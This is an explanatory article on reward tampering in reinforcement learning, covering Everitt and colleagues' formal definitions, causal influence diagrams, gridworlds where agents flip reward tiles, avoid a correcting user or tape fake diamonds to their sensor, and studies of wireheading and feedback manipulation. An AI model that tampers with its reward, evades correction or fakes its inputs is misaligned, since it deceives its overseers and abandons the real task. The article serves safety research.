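# Reward tampering: the formal definitions and the recorded cases they cover

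## What are reward tampering and causal influence diagrams?

Reward tampering is an artificial agent's interference with the process that computes its own reward. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers use the reward to convey a task. For example, a chess program earns a point for a win, and a warehouse robot earns one for a correctly packed box. If the system can interfere with how points are awarded, it may earn them without doing the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) formally defined the problem and described agents that gain nothing by tampering. They used causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision problem whose arrows show what causes what and what the agent knows when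 it acts.

### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic setup in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation from its environment. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and the agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of those numbers.

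The standard mathematical form of this picture is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the world reached that state. An episode is one run of the process from a starting state to a final one. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, an episode of length m has states S₁ to Sₘ, a reward Rₜ in each state, and actions A₁ to Aₘ₋₁ (the agent takes no action in the final state). An agent that does not know the MDP in advance plays many episodes. In the protocol of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it chooses a policy at the start of each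 episode and can use what it has learned to choose a better one for the next.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate all this with a small gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The board holds three rocks, one diamond and a goal area, and the agent pushes a rock or diamond by walking into it from the neighbouring cell. The reward at time t is

Rₜ = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

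The agent collects this reward in every state, so its total is higher if it gets the diamond into the goal area sooner. If an episode has 20 states and the diamond is in the goal area from the tenth onwards, the total is 11. If the agent also pushes a rock in at the fifteenth, the reward is zero from that state on and the total is 5.

The formalism puts no limit on what a state may contain. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state may be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. For an agent acting in the wider world, it may be the state of the whole universe, including the computer that calculates the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that some physical system has to compute the reward function, and that this system is a part of the world that actions can change.

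Ordinary work with MDPs also assumes that the designer can write down a reward function that an agent maximizes by doing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and separate two quantities. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive from a reward function that encouraged the task the designer has in mind. To keep both in one model, they write the reward as R(Sₜ; Θ), where the parameter Θ (theta) determines which reward function is in force. In the gridworld, Θ could be a pair of weights, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. If the designer mixed up the signs, the implemented function would reward rocks instead of diamonds as intended, and an agent that maximizes observed reward would fetch rocks.

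The reward process produces the observed reward from the state of the world. It typically includes the implemented reward function, which is a program or a trained model, and a mechanism that gathers sensory data for it. Often it also includes a way for the user to update the function. Everitt and colleagues divide tampering by which part of this process it affects. Reward function tampering is inappropriate influence on the implemented function or on the feedback that trains it, and input tampering is inappropriate influence on the information the function receives about the state. Either can occur when the agent acts in the same environment where the rewards are computed, most plainly when it keeps learning during deployment.

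### Gaming and tampering

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter present the work to general readers in a blog post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They use "reward hacking" for all loopholes that earn an agent undeserved reward, and they divide these into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, and reward tampering, where it changes the function.

Suppose a library buys a robot to reshelve returned books, and a program on the library's computer gives it one point for every book it shelves. The robot learns to pull books off a shelf and put them straight back. This is called gaming, because the robot exploits a flaw in the scoring rule without changing the program. Suppose instead that the robot uses a network connection to rewrite the program so that each book earns a thousand points. That would be tampering even if the original rule had been flawless.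 The AI company Anthropic compares reward tampering to a person hacking into an employer's payroll system to add a zero to their monthly salary.

A better reward function fixes the first robot but not the second, which can overwrite a good function as easily as a bad one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces the second problem to an assumption that designers commonly make without noticing, that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. This assumption holds for an agent in a sealed simulation but fails in the real world, where every specification has a physical form, such as a file on a computer or a preference in somebody's head.

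That last case can be hard to classify. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that directs traffic and is rewarded for satisfying its users. It might give them good directions, or it might nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The nudging resembles tampering because it changes the preferences that define the task, but no clear boundary separates it from ordinary service. Krakovna and colleagues also treat tampering as one of the difficulties within specification gaming, their name for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without the intended outcome, whereas the 2021 definitions of reward tampering explicitly exclude gaming.

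Krakovna and colleagues maintain a public catalogue of AI systems gaming their objectives. It held around 60 examples in April 2020. Rogero (2026) surveys more recent cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Decision analysts devised influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do when its designers train it to optimize a given objective. For that, the arrows have to show causes and not just statistical association, which is why the diagrams are called "causal" influence diagrams.

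A diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and the arrows never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamond nodes are utilities, the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximizes; in reinforcement learning these are the rewards. Round nodes, called chance nodes, are all the other variables. A solid arrow runs into a round or diamond node and means that the variable at its tail may causally affect the variable at its head. A dotted arrow, called an information link, runs into a square node and means that the agent knows the value at the tail when it makes the decision. The policy may use only the values supplied by these links.

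In the diagram of an ordinary MDP with an episode of three states, the states are round nodes in a chain, S₁ → S₂ → S₃. A solid arrow runs from each state to its own diamond, R₁, R₂ or R₃. The actions, A₁ and A₂, are squares. Dotted arrows run from S₁ to A₁ and from S₂ to A₂, since the agent sees the current state before it acts. Solid arrows run from A₁ to S₂ and from A₂ to S₃, since each action helps determine the next state. No arrow runs from S₁ to A₂ because, by the Markov assumption, an agent that can see S₂ doesn't need S₁.

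This version suits an agent that already knows the transition and reward functions. For an agent that has to learn them, Everitt and colleagues add round nodes for the functions' unknown parameters. These nodes have arrows into the states and rewards but no information link to any action, which represents the agent's ignorance of the parameters. The second action then gets dotted arrows from the earlier state, action and reward, because these now carry information about the hidden parameters.

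Each round or diamond node has a probability distribution given the nodes that point to it. These distributions are specified separately from the diagram, so the same diagram fits the rocks-and-diamonds game and any other known MDP of that length.

### The path rule

By Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn increases its observed reward. In a causal influence diagram, the first condition requires a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a variable X, and the second requires a chain from X to a reward. The path rule follows from these conditions and states that influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision node to a reward node.

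In the three-step diagram, S₂ meets the condition because it lies on the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. S₁ does not, because no action comes before it. A variable also fails the condition if no path leads from it to a reward. For example, suppose the agent left footprints on the board, and neither the rewards nor the later states depended on them. The diagram would have an arrow from A₁ to the footprints but none leading out of them, so making footprints could not be an instrumental goal. Once the reward function is a node that the actions can alter, there is a path from action to reward function to reward, and the condition no longer rules out tampering.

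Designers can use the rule to remove an unwanted incentive. *Agent Incentives* describes a system that chooses posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so a path runs from the decision through the opinions to the reward, and the system may get more reward by manipulating the user. The user's original opinions are not on such a path because the system cannot change them. If the designers instead reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, the arrow from the influenced opinions to the reward disappears, and so does any instrumental goal to shift those opinions. This fix depends on the model accurately predicting what the user would have clicked without the influence of earlier posts.

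If every path from a variable to a reward passes through at least one of the agent's own later actions, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for that variable is to make it more informative about something else. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a fitness tracker as its running example. A system recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user fit. It cannot observe physical activity, so it relies on the tracker's step count, which affects fitness only through the recommendation. If the system could alter the tracker, it would gain from a firmware update that made the count more accurate, but not from inflating the count, because that would make its recommendations worse. The result does not apply to physical activity, because exercise also affects fitness directly. The result also depends on the later action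 serving the same reward as the earlier one. If another agent with different aims made the recommendation, a system that could alter the tracker might well gain by giving that agent a false count.

### Why a diagram can only rule goals out

Under the path rule, if no path runs from the agent's decisions through X to its reward, X cannot carry influence between them, whatever the probabilities are. A path makes influence possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a node's distribution need not depend on every node with an arrow into it. For example, if the gridworld's reward function gave a reward of 1 in every state, the diagram would still have a path from A₁ through S₂ to R₂, but the agent would gain nothing by moving a diamond. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to assert that instrumental goals are absent.

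*Agent Incentives* supplies the theorem behind this, for diagrams with a single decision. (The choice of a whole policy for an MDP can count as one decision.) Its central notion is the instrumental control incentive, which answers the question of whether the agent's influence on X would matter if one could detach it from everything else the decision does. Write X_d for the value X would have taken had the agent chosen d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X, given what it observes, if under every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d for which

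E[U with X set to X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations],

where U is total utility and the rest of the world responds to the decision the agent actually made. In the click example, say the best policy shows political posts, and users whose opinions those posts have shaped click on 60 per cent of them. Users whose opinions had been shaped by apolitical posts would click on 40 per cent of the same political posts. Since the posts are identical in the two cases, the difference of 20 points comes through the opinions alone, and the system has an instrumental control incentive on them.

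The theorem is that a single-decision diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of probabilities compatible with the diagram produces the incentive, though the system somebody has built may have different probabilities. A designer can therefore rule out the incentive when no such path exists, but can't rule it out from the diagram alone when one does.

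The requirement that the path start at a decision corrected an earlier definition. The 2019 paper with the fitness tracker had defined incentives by which variables an agent would benefit from controlling if it could. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that on this definition a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even when the program cannot make that happen. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training an agent on each step's own reward plus an overseer's approval, uses the corrected criterion to prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has one only on the results of the current step. The diagrams also remain in use, for instance in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

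A finding of "no incentive" depends on which arrows the modeller left out, because each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. A designer who omits the arrow from the agent's actions to the reward computer, believing the agent could never reach it, has already assumed that the agent can't tamper with the computer. The diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is, or whether a given system is capable enough to act on it. They treat the system as an agent that optimizes its reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* calls this a kind of fiction for a system that has finished training and no longer receives reward, though the fiction is useful as long as it predicts behaviour. Finally, an agent may influence a variable as a side effect, without any incentive to do so, as when a robot with nothing to gain from altering its reward function knocks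 over the computer that runs it.

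## When does an agent tamper with its reward function?

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function for the whole episode, so an agent in it can't tamper with that function. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a slightly larger process, in which the reward function is part of the world.

### A reward function that can change

The larger process has two reward parameters where the ordinary one has a single Θ. The intended parameter, Θ∗, determines the intended reward function. The implemented parameter, Θₜ, determines the function that the reward program or reward model actually computes at time t. The same state then has two rewards:

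observed reward: Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward: R(Sₜ; Θ∗)

The formula R never changes, only the parameter inside it, which in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld is the pair of weights.

The full state of the world is now the pair (Sₜ, Θₜ), where Sₜ covers everything except the implemented parameter. The designer chooses the first parameter, Θ₁, with the intended one in mind but may miss it. After that the parameter follows a rule of the form

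P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ∗, Sₜ, Aₜ).

The next parameter depends on the present one because reward functions mostly stay the same. It depends on Θ∗ because a user who corrects the function has the intended task in mind, and on the state and the action because the agent may cause or prevent a change.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that Θₜ has no direct effect on the next state Sₜ₊₁. This is true in the gridworld, where a rock moves when the agent pushes it, whatever the rock is worth. The assumption fails where other parties can read an agent's reward function and respond to it. An agent might then benefit from changing its own function so that others will trust it with a contract.

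### Intended conditions

Many changes to the implemented reward function are welcome. A user who sees a robot collecting the wrong objects will want to change the weights, and the robot may have helped prompt the change by asking. So a definition of tampering shouldn't include every change the agent causes.

The 2021 definition instead starts from the designer's assumptions. A designer who sets up a reward function, and a way of updating it, expects the implemented function to match the intended one as long as certain conditions hold, called the intended conditions. For a reward program on a computer, one condition might be that only the user writes to the file with the weights. For a reward model that learns from a user's ratings, it might be that the user has seen what the agent did and rates it freely. An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the implemented function,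 or the feedback that trains it, by breaking such a condition.

A wrong reward function therefore doesn't prove that the agent tampered with it. If the designer mixed up the signs, Θ₁ differs from Θ∗ before the agent has done anything, and an agent that exploits the mistake is gaming the reward. An agent could also tamper and leave the function correct. Suppose only the user is supposed to write to the file that holds the weights. An agent that replaces the designer's mistaken weights with the intended ones still breaks the condition.

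An agent can tamper with its reward function even by keeping it unchanged. If the user is about to correct the function's weights and the agent locks the user out, Θₜ₊₁ equals Θₜ only because the agent violated the condition that the user's corrections take effect.

### The gridworld with reward tiles

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a minimal game in which the reward weights are tiles on the board. Their 2021 figure has one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, with one tile for the diamond weight and another for the rock weight. It also has a tile for the user, below the agent and beside a wall. The August 2019 version of the paper had three rocks and no user. Code for that older layout is available in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a set of small test environments.

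Each weight is either +1 or −1 and switches when the agent walks onto its tile. The observed reward at time t is

Rₜ = (diamond weight at t) × (diamonds in goal area) + (rock weight at t) × (rocks in goal area).

The intended weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. DeepMind's code starts with these weights, so the reward function is correct until someone changes it. The table below shows the reward per time step for the 2021 board, which has two rocks. The last column shows the reward if the designer mixed up the signs at the start.

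| In the goal area | Initial and intended weights (+1, −1) | Rock weight switched (+1, +1) | Signs mixed up (−1, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two rocks | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diamond and two rocks | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The most the agent can earn under the initial weights is 1 per step, by delivering the diamond and leaving the rocks alone. If it first walks over the rock tile and then moves all three objects into the goal area, it earns 3 per step. This requires a goal area with room for three objects, and the one in DeepMind's main level has four cells. The user still judges the result by the intended weights, which make it worth −1 per step, worse than if the agent had never moved.

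The detour takes time, so the gain from tampering depends on the length of the episode, and in a long episode almost any detour yields more reward than staying honest. In the earlier example of a 20-state episode, an honest agent collected 11. If the tampering agent has all three objects in place from the fifteenth state, it collects 3 in each of the last six states, or 18, while the intended reward totals −6. If it has them in place only from the eighteenth, it collects 9, which is less than the honest agent's 11. Both sums ignore any reward it collects on the way.

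The tiles give the agent more to gain from tampering than in the version of the game that Everitt and colleagues describe in their blog post. In that version, the agent pushes a word on the board so that the reward comes from rocks instead of diamonds. This increases its reward only because there are more rocks than diamonds. With separate tiles, one rock is enough, because the agent keeps the diamond's reward and adds the rock's. DeepMind's code includes a board with one diamond and one rock, on which tampering raises the highest possible reward from 1 to 2 per step.

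The user's tile matters most when the initial weights are wrong. Suppose the designer mixed up their signs, and the user corrects both weights when the agent visits the user's tile. Without the visit, the agent can earn 2 per step by delivering the rocks. After the visit, it can earn at most 1. If it walks over the diamond tile instead, it can earn 3, so an agent that maximizes observed reward will avoid the user and switch the diamond weight itself. Either walk would change the reward function through the agent's own movements, but if the designer's condition was that the user decides the weights, only the walk to the diamond tile is tampering.

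### From action to parameter to reward

In the causal influence diagram for a three-state episode of this process, each reward has one arrow from the state Sₜ and another from the implemented reward parameter Θₜ. The agent's first action can therefore affect the rewards through two kinds of path. The agent can move diamonds or rocks, which affects the rewards through the state, along the paths A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃. It can also change how its reward function values whatever is on the board, which affects them through the reward parameter, along A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ and A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃.

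Under the path rule, the diagram allows for an instrumental goal to influence Θ₂. The gridworld shows that such a goal can arise, since the agent can raise its best observed reward from 1 to 3 by switching the rock weight. Everitt and colleagues conclude more generally (Claim 1) that a standard reinforcement learning agent (one that maximizes observed reward) may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

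They name one exception, a reward function that already gives maximal reward in every state. No change to such a function can raise the agent's reward, but because it rewards all states equally, it also gives the agent no reason to do the task.

The "may" also covers less extreme cases. If there are no rocks on the board, the diamond earns 1 per step under its initial weight and −1 under the other, and the rock weight has no effect. No combination of tiles beats the initial one, so the agent gains nothing by switching them, although all the arrows remain. This depends on each tile offering only two values. A real reward program may accept any number, and an agent that could write a thousand into the file would gain even on the board without rocks.

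### The act and the incentive

An agent can tamper without having an incentive to, and the reverse is also possible. Tampering is an event, so we can check for it by comparing what happened with the intended conditions and seeing whether the agent broke one. An incentive to tamper is a feature of the decision problem, and we look for it by following paths through the diagram and then working out the rewards.

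An agent in the gridworld may have a strong incentive to switch the rock weight but never do so because it has not explored that part of the board. Another agent may cross the rock tile only because it lies on the shortest path to the diamond. That agent changes its reward function but gains nothing from doing so, and some of the designs that Everitt and colleagues propose would do the same.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) face the same difficulty in *REALab*, where they try to measure tampering in a simulated three-dimensional world. Their platform has no protected channel for reward. It stores the reward in a physical object called a register, for example as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent can push the blocks. They measure corruption as the difference between the value that the supervising program wrote to the register and the value that the agent later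 read from it.

A large gap shows that something disturbed the register, but an agent with no incentive to tamper may also cause one, for instance by bumping into a block while exploring at random. The physics of the simulation may also corrupt a register without the agent's involvement. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the corruption together with how well the agent did the real task, and comparing both with a baseline agent. Even then, the result is only indirect evidence about an incentive to tamper.

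The arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ in the diagram represents every way the agent's action can affect the implemented parameter, including a visit to the user. A path through Θ₂ therefore means the agent may have a goal to influence the reward function, but the diagram doesn't show whether that influence would be tampering. Determining that still requires checking the intended conditions.

### How the definition changed between 2019 and 2021

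The paper did not always make this separation. In the version of August 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined a tampering incentive purely by the shape of the diagram. An agent had one for any variable that lay on a path from its actions to its reward, provided that the variable could affect the reward without passing through the agent's own later decisions. (Otherwise the agent might only want the variable to be more informative.)

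This definition is much too wide. The diamond's position lies on the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, so under the definition an agent that wants to push the diamond into the goal area has a tampering incentive, even though pushing the diamond is its task. The 2019 text avoided this result in practice by looking only at paths that ran through the reward parameter, or through the feedback or sensory input behind the reward. It also explained tampering better in words, saying that an agent normally changes reality to match its objective, whereas a tampering agent changes the objective to match reality. An image classifier that learns the right labels is doing the first, and one that arranges for every label to count as correct is doing the second. The formal definition could not express that difference. The 2021 version does so by using the paths to describe instrumental goals and the intended conditions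 to specify which influence is tampering.

The 2019 version also had three types of tampering, while the later one has two, tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. The third type, feedback tampering, arises in online reward modelling, where a reward model learns from data that a user supplies while the agent is operating. The agent can then raise its reward by influencing the data.

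The illustration is another gridworld, with an expert and a fool in place of the reward tiles. At the start of each episode, the user's true weights for diamonds and rocks are each set to +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the agent visits the expert, the reward model receives the true weights. If it visits the fool, who is happy with anything, the model receives +1 for both. The board has one diamond and three rocks. An agent that visits the expert and delivers only what the user wants can expect ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 per step once the objects are in place. An agent that visits the fool delivers everything and observes a reward of 4 per step, but the delivered objects are worth 0 to the user on average, because each true weight averages 0.

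Everitt and colleagues concluded that a standard agent with a reward model may have an incentive to tamper with feedback, unless the model ignores the feedback. In the 2021 version, they count this as reward function tampering. Merging feedback tampering into that category makes sense because feedback matters to the agent only through the reward function it produces. Misleading the person who trains a reward model and overwriting the model's file call for different safeguards, but both alter Θₜ₊₁ by breaking a condition the designer relied on. In the gridworld, that condition is that the feedback comes from someone who knows what the user wants.

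### Does the definition depend too much on intent?

Everitt and colleagues admit that nobody can identify tampering in a standard Markov decision process, because it depends on what one reads as the reward function. In the gridworld with reward tiles, for example, one can treat the two weights as ordinary features of the state, like the positions of the rocks. The formula for the reward then never changes, since it always multiplies the weights by the counts. An agent that walks over the rock tile and fills the goal area has found the best policy for that process. Its behaviour no longer counts as tampering, although the states, actions and rewards are the same as before.

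A mathematically valid but silly description can also make tampering appear where there is none. If one treats the number of diamonds in the goal area as a "reward parameter" and the rest of the board as the state, pushing the diamond into the goal area raises the reward that the agent gets for any given arrangement of rocks. The push therefore looks like a change to the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues took the movable words in their blog post's gridworld from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which blocks of text on the board state some of the rules and the player can change those rules by pushing the blocks. The game's designer intended players to do this, but the same push is tampering in the gridworld because its designer wanted diamonds.

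One objection to defining tampering by the designer's assumptions is that "tampering" then only means behaviour the designer dislikes. Designers rarely write their assumptions down, so a company embarrassed by its system could decide afterwards that the system had broken an unstated condition, or just as easily that it had not. The developer and the user may also have assumed different things, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

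REALab measures corruption directly, without considering the agent's intent. The measurement needs a correct value for comparison, which people supply when they decide what the supervising program should write to the register. This is harmless in a simulation because the decision is in the code. It is a much bigger problem in the case that Kumar and colleagues use to motivate their work, an automated assistant that learns from its user's stated satisfaction. There they define corruption as the difference between what the user reports and what the user would prefer under idealized conditions, before any manipulation. That standard is at least as hard to specify as a designer's assumptions. Kumar and colleagues also say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that fails to preserve the conditions the feedback needs.

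The better reply to the objection is that a definition of tampering needs some reference to intent, and that this is less of a problem than it seems. A user's correction and an agent's hack can change Θₜ in exactly the same way, so a definition based only on the change would have to count both as tampering or neither. Reward gaming also depends on intent, since a reward function is flawed only by comparison with what somebody wanted from it.

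The damage is limited for two reasons. First, intent only sets the standard. Once a designer has said that only the user may write to the weights file, whether the agent wrote to it is a question of fact that can be checked in the file's history. Designers can also state such conditions before they switch a system on, which leaves them much less room to reinterpret the conditions later. Second, finding the agent's incentives hardly requires the intended reward function. To find that the agent gains by switching the rock weight, one needs to know how the program computes the observed reward and what the agent can reach, but not what the user wanted from the rocks.

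The reply is weakest where the reward comes from a person's judgement. A designer can assume that the user rates the agent "freely", but people routinely influence one another's opinions by legitimate means, and an assistant that explains its work well will raise its ratings. The formalism doesn't define how much persuasion violates the condition, so the designer would have to decide.

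## When does an agent tamper with the input to its reward function?

A reward function takes information about the world as input, usually from a sensor such as a camera. An agent that can't change the function may still be able to change what the sensor delivers. If a cleaning robot earns reward when the floor looks clean to its camera, it can put a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens and earn the same reward as it would for vacuuming.

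### A model with a sensor in it

In the model of reward function tampering, the reward depended directly on the state Sₜ. To describe input tampering, Everitt and colleagues put an observation between the two:

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

The state is now hidden. Oₜ is what the sensor delivers, and the observation parameter Θᴼₜ determines how that depends on the world. For a camera, Θᴼₜ might include where the lens points and whether anything covers it. The reward function works from the observations and actions so far:

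Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ; Θₜ)

The agent's policy may use the same history, because an earlier observation can contain information that the current one lacks. This setup is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent has to act on incomplete observations.

Designers expect Θᴼₜ to vary within an intended range. For example, when a robot turns its head, a diamond may move across the image or out of it. An agent tampers with its reward function's input when it pushes Θᴼₜ outside that range. Like the intended conditions for the reward function, the range is based on the designer's assumptions.

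The agent's first action can now affect the next observation, and through it the next reward, in two ways. It can change the world, along the path A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, or it can change the sensor, along A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂. An agent that maximizes observed reward will take whichever path yields more reward. By the path rule, a standard reinforcement learning agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its input (Claim 6). Protecting the reward program from changes doesn't remove this incentive, because the second path doesn't alter the program.

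### A view full of fake diamonds

The example is another board with rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four squares, up and to the right of it, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds in its most recent view of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four squares in view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent walks, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

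The board has one real diamond, which the agent can deliver by stepping up and then right. If every diamond in view gives one point, this earns 1 point per step. An agent that first tapes four fake diamonds to its lens can earn 4 points per step once its whole view falls on the goal area, without moving anything. If this takes 12 steps longer than the honest delivery, then after the honest agent has collected reward for 17 steps, the tampering agent has collected it for 5 and leads by 20 points to 17. Its lead grows from there. The reward function stays the same, so a log of changes to the program would show nothing unusual.

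Claim 6 is only that an agent "may" have this goal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) derives conditions under which tampering is always the better choice. (Wireheading is an older word for seizing one's own reward signal, after rats that neglected food to stimulate electrodes in their brains.) Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. In every state, the agent can tamper for an expected reward of 1 whatever the world is like, while no honest action can bring more than some limit r below 1. Tampering at every step is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. An honest first action, even with the best possible future after it, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so tampering is worth at least 1 − r more.

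These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The agent with the fake diamonds doesn't meet them, since it has to walk to a tile first, but it still gains from tampering. Africa and Ting also had two small language models grade their own answers and used the grades as reward. The grades rose without a corresponding rise in accuracy.

Tampering can also ruin an agent's work even when it earns very little reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for the task and for relieving three internal needs, such as a need for new views of the board. The reward for relieving needs equalled the drop in the sum of their squares. Each need started at 0.5, so this extra reward could total at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 per episode. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Metoyer classes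 this action as input tampering in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because it changes the reward function's inputs, not the function itself.

An agent could earn at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked by pressing the reset once or twice and still reaching the goal, but never more than 0.75 in total if it abandoned the task. Yet the agent learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. An influence diagram describes what an optimal agent would gain, and a learning algorithm can fall far short of that.

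### Why the definition refers to task-relevant features

Defining input tampering as a change in how the observation depends on the full state of the world would miss the most familiar case. Suppose a camera watches the goal area and the agent holds a picture of a diamond in front of the lens. The full state includes the picture, and the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The observation depends on the full state in the same way as before, so this definition wouldn't count the agent's action as tampering.

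Everitt and colleagues therefore relate the observation to the task-relevant features of the state, which here are the positions of the diamonds. They define this relationship, "somewhat loosely" as they put it, by what would happen if someone intervened on such a feature. Suppose someone had just moved a diamond into the goal area. This would normally change the camera's image, but with the picture in place the image would stay the same. So although the camera still works, its image no longer depends on where the diamonds are.

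In the model, the picture then belongs to Θᴼₜ, while Sₜ covers the task-relevant features and everything else Θᴼₜ leaves out. The modeller therefore also has to decide which features are relevant to the task.

### Tampering or gaming?

Everitt and colleagues call input tampering a specific variety of gaming. The reward function still computes exactly what its designer programmed, but it is flawed because it rewards images of diamonds without checking that the diamonds are real. A better function could give no reward for a fake.

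Input tampering doesn't fit neatly into the usual contrast between gaming and tampering, because it both exploits a flaw in the reward function and interferes with the reward process. Unlike other gaming, it involves changing how the observations reflect the task. The library robot that pulled books off the shelf and put them back did not tamper with its input. Its sensor correctly registered every book it shelved, and the flaw was in what the function rewarded.

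The line between gaming a reward function and tampering with its input is hard to draw in practice. Suppose the cleaning robot sweeps dirt under a rug. The camera never showed the floor under the rug, so the robot has only moved the dirt to a place where the reward function doesn't count it, which is gaming. If the robot instead pulls the rug over the dirt, it hides a patch of floor that the camera used to show, which looks like input tampering. The room may end up exactly the same in both cases. If the designer expected the robot to move rugs while cleaning, even pulling the rug over the dirt may fall within what the designer intended.

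A hypothetical example from the 2021 paper raises the same difficulty. A self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. If the car triggered the bug by sending the receiver a malformed message, it changed how the receiver reports positions. But if the receiver has always given the wrong coordinates in one tunnel and the car drove in, one could say that the sensor never changed and that the reward function overvalues the tunnel. The intended range settles the question only if the designer had thought about tunnels. Similar doubts apply to a robot hand that appeared to grasp an object only because of where the camera stood.

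### The delusion box and shared sensors

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), had already studied agents that control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box runs any program the agent writes for it and gives the agent the output as its observation. They asked which of four idealized learning agents would use the box.

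A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as one part of the observation, so it programs the box to set that part to the maximum of 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p. Not using it gives at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes that the reward would be 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever p > 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists.

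An agent with a goal defined by its observations also uses the box, as does an agent rewarded for predicting its observations. Both have to replace the observations they receive from the world, so they can no longer perceive it. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from data it programmed itself.

An agent may avoid tampering with its sensor if doing so would blind it and it still needs to see. In the basic model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent and the reward function share one sensor, so the observation also affects the reward through the agent's next action, along the path Oₜ → Aₜ → Rₜ₊₁. An agent that covers its lens with fakes may act worse afterwards, which gives it some reason to keep the sensor accurate. That reason is stronger when the agent has more left to find out. In the gridworld, an agent with four fake diamonds on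 its lens only has to find the goal area. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has more to lose from blindness when the world can alter its code, because it then has to watch for threats.

If the reward function has its own sensor, the agent loses even this reason not to tamper. For example, if the cleaning robot steers by a camera on its body and the reward function uses one on the ceiling, the robot can tape a picture over the ceiling camera and still see as well as before. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent can similarly fake its reward without changing the rest of its observation. Installing a separate camera as a safeguard therefore strengthens the net incentive to tamper, and the designer has to rely on keeping that camera out of the agent's reach.

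### Why the agent can't just use today's sensor

If an agent judges predicted futures by its current reward function, it gains nothing from replacing that function later. But this alone doesn't prevent input tampering, because the current function also rewards fake diamonds. Ring and Orseau point out that even a Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, could use the delusion box.

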